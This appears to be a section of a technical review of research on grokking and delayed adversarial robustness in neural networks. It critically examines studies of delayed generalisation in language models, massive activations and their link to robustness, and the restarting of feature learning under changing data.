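Tan and Huang's proof that robustness leads to generalisation gives no guarantee for modular addition. A more basic problem is that the averaging classifier generalises almost perfectly but is fragile. In the delayed-robustness experiments, robustness improved after clean accuracy had levelled off, so this improvement came too late to have caused the high accuracy.

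Tan and Huang also call the weight norm a sufficient condition for grokking. This can't hold for all data, because in the "misgrokking" experiment by Lyu, Jin and colleagues, weight decay moved a network from a solution that generalised to one that didn't.

Tan and Huang also found that, before grokking, networks trained in the usual way on modular addition hadn't learned basic rules such as a + b = b + a. Their method for speeding up generalisation involves learning this rule. Knowing it in effect gives a network much more training data, and grokking comes sooner with more data. If 30% of the addition table is in the training set, about 51% of the entries are either in it or mirror an entry that is.

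However, this rule differs from robustness to small perturbations. With one-hot inputs, swapping two different numbers moves the input a distance of 2 but leaves the answer the same, while changing just one of them moves it only √2 and changes the answer. Tan and Huang's robustness-based measures follow the progress of grokking, but that correlation doesn't show that robustness causes grokking.

### Data on which longer training helps

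Late training is most likely to help when a network already relies on the right features but also has leftover weights in directions that the task doesn't use. The 100-cluster example has 9,900 such directions. Take the averaging classifier, with u rescaled to length 1, and add a random vector r that lies in the unused directions. If weight decay shrinks r while the loss keeps the useful part in place, the results are as follows:

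| Length of r | Average distance to the boundary | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attacks of length 5 | Accuracy under attacks of length 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.2 | 99.9% | 3% | 0% |
| 1 | 7.1 | 100% | 98% | 0% |
| 0 | 10 | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Accuracy against attacks of length 5 rises from 3% to 98% after clean accuracy has almost reached its maximum. The classifier learns no new features during this rise, even though it looks like delayed robustness. Weight decay only removes useless weights, as in the earlier 784-pixel example, and it can't move the boundary further away than 10. To withstand an attack of length 20, the classifier would have to represent the clusters separately.

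More training can bring a network close to the best robustness that its features allow. If each class forms a single cluster, averaging is already the best solution. If the classes contain many clusters, a ReLU network may need more detailed labels or a different activation to become robust. If accuracy depends on many weak features, extra training may make the network less robust.

Real image datasets probably combine these cases. In MNIST, for example, the ten labels separate the digits, but a single class can contain several clusters because some people write a 7 with a bar and others write it without one.

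## Do these effects appear in language models and in ordinary training?

Standard grokking is rare outside small, artificial tasks. Researchers have found skills in language models that improve long after the training loss has levelled off, but use looser definitions of grokking. Late robustness appears in more kinds of network, including one family of language models, where the effect is slight and comes early in training.

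Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, argue that grokking is an "edge case", a surprising effect with little bearing on practical deep learning. Most examples come from small algorithmic datasets, and the effect weakens as the dataset grows. Image networks have needed much larger starting weights than usual to show it. When they wrote the paper, attempts to find standard grokking in realistic settings had failed. They still think grokking is useful for testing broad theories of learning, but see little value in explaining it for its own sake.

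Experiments showing delayed generalisation on images used enlarged starting weights, but most of the delayed-robustness experiments used ordinary ones. Jeffares and van der Schaar mention that adversarial robustness can keep improving after validation performance levels off.

### Delayed skills in language models

Grokking is hard to define for a language model. The model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) and sees most of its training text only about once. Researchers then test it on different tasks, so no training accuracy corresponds directly to the test accuracy.

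In *Language Models "Grok" to Copy*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2024) trained models with 162 million parameters on 40 billion tokens. Each test input contained 50 sequences of random tokens, followed by the start of one of them, which the model had to complete. The training loss levelled off after about 5 billion tokens, but copying accuracy stayed low until 10 billion and jumped at about 15 billion. With attention dropout, a form of regularisation, the jump came earlier, at 10 billion.

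The training loss covers every kind of prediction, so it doesn't show when a model has learned to copy from its training text. Lv and colleagues therefore also measured how much earlier context improved the model's predictions. This improvement stopped growing after about 1.85 billion tokens, long before the jump.

But copying random text exactly is harder than using context in ordinary text, and the scoring may exaggerate the jump. Each missing ending has six tokens, and the model must get all of them right. If it gets each token right independently with probability 0.5, it completes only 1.6% of the sequences, compared with 53% at a probability of 0.9.

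Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, studied ten checkpoints of OLMoE, a language model with 7 billion parameters. They counted a training text as memorised once its loss was low and stayed close to its final value. They then grouped the texts by when this happened and matched each group with similar benchmark questions on mathematics, code, common sense or specialist knowledge.

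Researchers report "local" grokking, in which accuracy on a group of questions rises after the loss on the matching texts has levelled off. They found no single moment when most test performance improved. The delay was longer for texts that the model memorised later.

Three features of the method weaken this evidence:

- A text's loss can become low before the model has seen that text, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. Their "memorised" texts may therefore include some that the model predicts well because it has already generalised.
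- They grouped the questions by when the model's answers became consistently right. Each group's accuracy must therefore rise at about its own step, even if the model as a whole improves smoothly.
- They fine-tuned every checkpoint to follow instructions before testing it, so the delay may not come from pretraining alone.

Their evidence of internal change is more relevant to feature learning. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of the many small networks in each layer. After the loss on the memorised texts had levelled off, different texts took increasingly similar routes through these networks. This similarity had a correlation of 0.93 to 0.98 with benchmark accuracy. But with at most ten checkpoints, any two quantities that change steadily will correlate strongly.

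Li and colleagues also prove a bound on test error that depends on the complexity of the routes. The proof assumes a fixed neural tangent kernel, so it can't explain why the routes change.

### A closer match to training and test sets

*A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the usual definition of grokking by creating stand-ins for the training and test sets. It used pairs of sentences such as "Raymond is selling this sketch" and "Raymond is selling this sketches". A model is correct on a pair if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%.

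A pair counted as exposed if either version of the phrase containing the contrast, here "this sketch" or "this sketches", appeared word for word in the text used for the first 2,000 training steps. In models with 60 million parameters, exposed pairs reached 80% accuracy 100 to 900 steps before unexposed ones, across five grammatical patterns. Random splits of the same sizes rarely produced such long delays. The difference between the two sentences' log-probabilities generally grew over the same period, so the improvement isn't just a product of the accuracy threshold.

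The delay may still have a simpler cause. Phrases that appear in the training text probably contain more common words, which a model learns sooner, and the random splits control for group size but not for word frequency. Phrases also count as "exposed" if they appear at any point in the 2,000 steps, so some may not have appeared yet when their group reached 80%.

The choice of datasets also favoured a positive result. From a benchmark of 67, Muckatira and colleagues kept only the six on which accuracy rose at a measurable time and which they could split by exposure. They then dropped the one that showed no delay, leaving five.

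The three studies measure different things:

| Study | Sign that the model has fitted its training data | Sign that it has generalised | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lv and colleagues | Overall training loss levels off | It copies random sequences | About 10 billion tokens |
| Li and colleagues | Loss on a group of texts is low and stable | It answers matching benchmark questions | Varies by group |
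| Muckatira and colleagues | 80% accuracy on exposed pairs | 80% accuracy on unexposed pairs | 100 to 900 steps |

None of them found the classic pattern of a near-perfect fit to the training data followed by a late jump in test performance on the same task. The internal changes may differ too. In small transformers trained on modular addition, the effective rank of a weight matrix falls around the time of grokking. Muckatira and colleagues found that after generalisation, the effective rank of the differences between a model's representations of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences rose.

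Longer training doesn't always help, even on arithmetic. In *Too Big to Think* (2025), a transformer with about 10.6 million parameters trained for 1.5 million steps on addition and subtraction. It reached about 98% accuracy on problems like those in its training set, but solved none of the 40 held-out combinations of 5 and 7. Holding out these combinations is a harder test than holding out random entries of a table, as most grokking experiments do.

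The November 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* takes a similar position to Jeffares and van der Schaar. It accepts that language models show "conceptually similar behaviour", but notes that nobody has shown that the quantitative results on grokking carry over to large-scale pretraining. Pretraining differs from the grokking experiments in dataset size, weight decay and the number of passes through the data.

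### What massive activations are

Most of the evidence on late robustness in language models comes from Fahradyan and colleagues, who link this robustness to "massive activations". At each layer, a transformer represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. In large language models, a few of these numbers are thousands of times larger than the rest. Under one common definition, an activation is massive if its size is above 100 and at least 1,000 times the median size.

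In language models, massive activations usually stay in the same positions and have similar values whatever the input. Earlier work found that setting them to zero badly harms a model's performance, while replacing them with their average values changes little. They therefore seem to act as fixed offsets that later layers rely on.

*Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) tested whether massive activations are a side effect of using one representation for several purposes. The researchers gave models with 160 million and 290 million parameters a separate channel for producing their answers, and massive activations formed again inside that channel. This suggests that massive activations have a function, but not that the function is robustness.

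### How a large activation moves a representation away from boundaries

In a ReLU network, a neuron with weights w and bias b switches on or off where w · x + b = 0. The distance from a representation x to this boundary is

|w · x + b| / ‖w‖.

For a neuron with weights (0.6, −0.8) and no bias, the representation (1, 1) is 0.2 from the neuron's boundary. If the first activation grows to 100, the distance becomes 59.2, so a small perturbation can no longer switch the neuron on or off.

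Fahradyan and colleagues prove a general version for one layer. Let xₖ be the large activation and x′ the vector of all the others, and split each neuron's weights into wₖ and w′ in the same way. For some number η between 0 and 1, they assume that

- the large activation dominates the representation: ‖x′‖ < η|xₖ|;
- every neuron in the layer gives it enough weight: |wₖ| > η‖w′‖.

Then x is more than a distance δ from every boundary in the layer if, for every neuron,

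|xₖ| > (δ‖w‖ + |b|) / (|wₖ| − η‖w′‖).

The proof takes the worst case, in which the other activations and the bias both offset the large activation's contribution. The numerator of the distance is then at least |xₖ|(|wₖ| − η‖w′‖) − |b|, and requiring this bound to exceed δ‖w‖ gives the condition.

The second assumption is hard to satisfy because it must hold for every neuron. The output of a neuron with weights (0, 1) does not depend on the first activation, so increasing that activation does not move the representation further from the neuron's boundary. Suppose a representation has one activation of 1,000 and 199 others of about 1. Then η must be at least about 0.014, and about 16% of neurons with random weights would violate the assumption. Training would have to change those weights for the guarantee to hold.

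A second theorem extends the result to a whole network with residual connections. ReLU outputs are never negative, so adding each layer's input to its output preserves a large positive activation from layer to layer. But a perturbation can grow by a factor of up to 1 + α per layer, where α is the most that any layer's weight matrix can stretch a vector. If α = 1, a perturbation can be 2,048 times as large when it reaches the twelfth layer, so the activation must be large enough to allow for this growth.

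The theorem places the large activation in the network's input. In practice it forms in an early layer, so the result covers only the layers after that one. The theorem also leaves out attention and normalisation, which transformers use.

If the guarantee held throughout a neighbourhood, no boundary would cross it and its local complexity would be zero. But local complexity in the trained transformers ranges from about 12 in the GPT-style model to nearly 2,500 in a small Pythia model. The theorem describes a way in which large activations can move boundaries away, but doesn't show that this leaves the area around real inputs free of boundaries.

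### Results in six networks

Fahradyan and colleagues tracked the sum of the three largest activations during training. It grew as local complexity fell and adversarial accuracy rose, both in the five networks they used to replicate delayed robustness and in the small Pythia model:

| Network | Data | Attack size ε | Where the large activations appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, with residual connections | MNIST | 0.03 | From the first layer |
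| ResNet18 | CIFAR10 | 0.0025 | Growing gradually from layer to layer |
| Vision transformer (Tiny) | CIFAR10 | 0.0025 | From early layers |
| Vision transformer (Small) | Imagenette | 0.0025 | From early layers, in the classification token |
| GPT-style transformer | Shakespeare | 0.01 | From early layers, in every token |
| Pythia, 160 million parameters | The Pile | 0.001 | From early layers, in every token |

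The difference between the vision and language transformers fits the proposed mechanism. A vision transformer classifies an image from one special token, so only that token needs to be far from the boundaries, whereas a language model predicts from every token.

In the fully connected network, large activations appeared in the same positions for images of the same class, but in different positions for different classes. This could separate the classes and leave the boundaries between them, as in region migration. But in the original finding in language models, massive activations hardly depend on the input, so the two effects may not have the same cause.

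Without residual connections, large activations still formed in the first layer of a fully connected network, but they faded in later layers. This supports the claim that residual connections carry these activations through the network.

### Removing the large activations

The three quantities could change together for an unrelated reason. To test for a causal link, Fahradyan and colleagues set the largest activations in trained transformers to zero and compared this with zeroing the same number of randomly chosen activations. They measured consistency, the share of predictions, correct or not, that stay the same under attack.

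| Network | Activations set to zero | Clean accuracy | Consistency | Local complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer (Tiny) | None | 71.88% | 39.84% | 47.55 |
| Vision transformer (Tiny) | Largest 4 | 59.38% | 21.88% | 61.97 |
| Vision transformer (Tiny) | Random 4 | 71.72% | 38.75% | 47.20 |
| GPT-style | None | 63.48% | 59.38% | 11.65 |
| GPT-style | Largest 4 | 25.98% | 1.95% | 43.09 |
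| GPT-style | Random 4 | 63.67% | 57.30% | 11.62 |
| Pythia 160M | None | 41.21% | 6.64% | 2,483.28 |
| Pythia 160M | Largest 6 | 21.09% | 0.98% | 3,255.83 |
| Pythia 160M | Random 6 | 40.55% | 6.05% | 2,517.70 |

The rise in local complexity is good evidence that the large activations keep boundaries away from the data, and exact pictures from SplineCam also support this. Zeroing the dominant activation entering the last layer of an MNIST network raised the number of regions on a slice from 3,083 to 4,558, and boundaries were again concentrated near the data.

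The effect on robustness is harder to interpret because the GPT-style model also lost much of its ability to do the task. Its consistency fell from 59.38% to 1.95%, and its clean accuracy fell from 63.48% to 25.98%. A damaged model may have many near-ties between possible answers, and an attack can easily change those predictions regardless of where the region boundaries are. Measuring consistency avoids counting wrong answers as failures, but it doesn't correct for smaller margins.

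Normalisation makes the problem worse because the transformers in these experiments rescale each representation before a layer uses it. Suppose a representation has 768 activations, one equal to 6,000 and the rest about 1 in size. Normalisation divides them all by about 216. If the large activation becomes zero, the divisor drops to about 1, so the other activations, and any perturbation to them, are about 200 times larger when they reach the next layer. This could harm both accuracy and robustness without any change in the boundaries.

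Zeroing random activations doesn't control for this, because it removes only activations of ordinary size. A fairer comparison would reduce clean accuracy by the same amount while leaving the large activations in place.

### Pythia

Pythia is a family of language models with public checkpoints from throughout training. Fahradyan and colleagues found that in the 1.4-billion-parameter model, large activations grew as local complexity fell and adversarial accuracy rose. They saw the same trend in Pythia models of other sizes.

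The robustness is slight, at least in Pythia 160M, the smallest model the paper describes in detail. Before any activations were removed, only 6.64% of the model's predictions stayed the same under attack. Adversarial accuracy can't be higher than that, because a prediction that stays correct also stays the same. Clean accuracy was 41.21%. The attack also omitted AutoAttack's random search, which the paper used only on images, so a failure of the gradient-based attacks could have gone unnoticed.

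The attacks changed token embeddings, not the text. A person typing a prompt can only use existing tokens, and a slightly altered embedding usually matches none of them. The results therefore don't show whether Pythia becomes more resistant to misspellings or harmful prompts.

The delay was also shorter than in the smaller experiments. Fahradyan and colleagues suggest that Pythia's much larger dataset speeds up region migration, since Humayun and colleagues found that delayed robustness appeared sooner on MNIST with more data.

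*Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* (Gallego-Feliciano, McClendon and colleagues, 2025) reports the ratio of the largest activation to the median in nine Pythia models. In middle layers, this ratio rose roughly as the logarithm of training time and was still rising when training ended at 143,000 steps. In the first and last few layers, it peaked within about 60,000 steps and then fell. Logarithmic growth is fastest at the start, so there is no sign of a sudden late change in the middle layers. The paper does not measure robustness.

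Like Pythia, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3 have large activations in every token, but Llama 2 does not. Fahradyan and colleagues leave open whether models like Llama 2 also become robust during training.

### Learning from changing data

Ideas from grokking may be useful even where grokking doesn't occur. A network trained first on one dataset often generalises worse on later data than a network trained on that data from scratch, an effect called primacy bias. Lyle and colleagues suggest that such a network resembles one that hasn't yet grokked, because it fits the new data with old features that don't suit it. If so, methods that restart feature learning should help in both cases.

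Lyle and colleagues control the effective learning rate, which for optimisers such as Adam is the learning rate divided by the norm of the weights. If the weights grow tenfold, each step changes them a tenth as much relative to their size, and the features change more slowly. Their method keeps the norm of each layer's weights fixed and raises the learning rate again, or "re-warms" it, when the network needs to learn new features.

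The first experiments used modular addition, with 20% of the addition table for training. Networks with a fixed weight norm generalised quickly and reliably, so the weights didn't have to shrink for the networks to generalise. Networks that had trained for several hundred thousand steps at a low learning rate also grokked when the rate was raised to 0.01, but not when it was raised to 0.001. Only the higher rate changed the features substantially.

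Feature learning alone wasn't enough, however. Networks with layer normalisation and fixed weight norms failed to generalise even at high effective learning rates. The normalisation made the attention layer's inputs too large, which made attention hard to train. Weight decay on the normalisation layer's scale solved the problem.

They also tested image classifiers on CIFAR10. Each network trained for 70 epochs on 10%, 50% or 100% of the images, then for another 70 on all of them. With re-warming and fixed weight norms, final test accuracy was about the same regardless of the share of images used in the first stage. Raising the learning rate without fixing the norms worked less well, and the features changed less in the second stage, even though the updates were similar in size. This supports the idea that the network needs to replace its old features, though a higher learning rate may also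 help in other ways.

The results were mixed in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards and its training data change as its behaviour improves. When the program made few updates per game step, repeatedly raising and lowering the learning rate worked about as well on Atari games as lowering it once. With more frequent updates, these cycles improved scores in several games but made training unstable in others, such as Seaquest. Performance improved more consistently when the researchers stopped the cycles after 40 million frames and then kept the learning rate constant.
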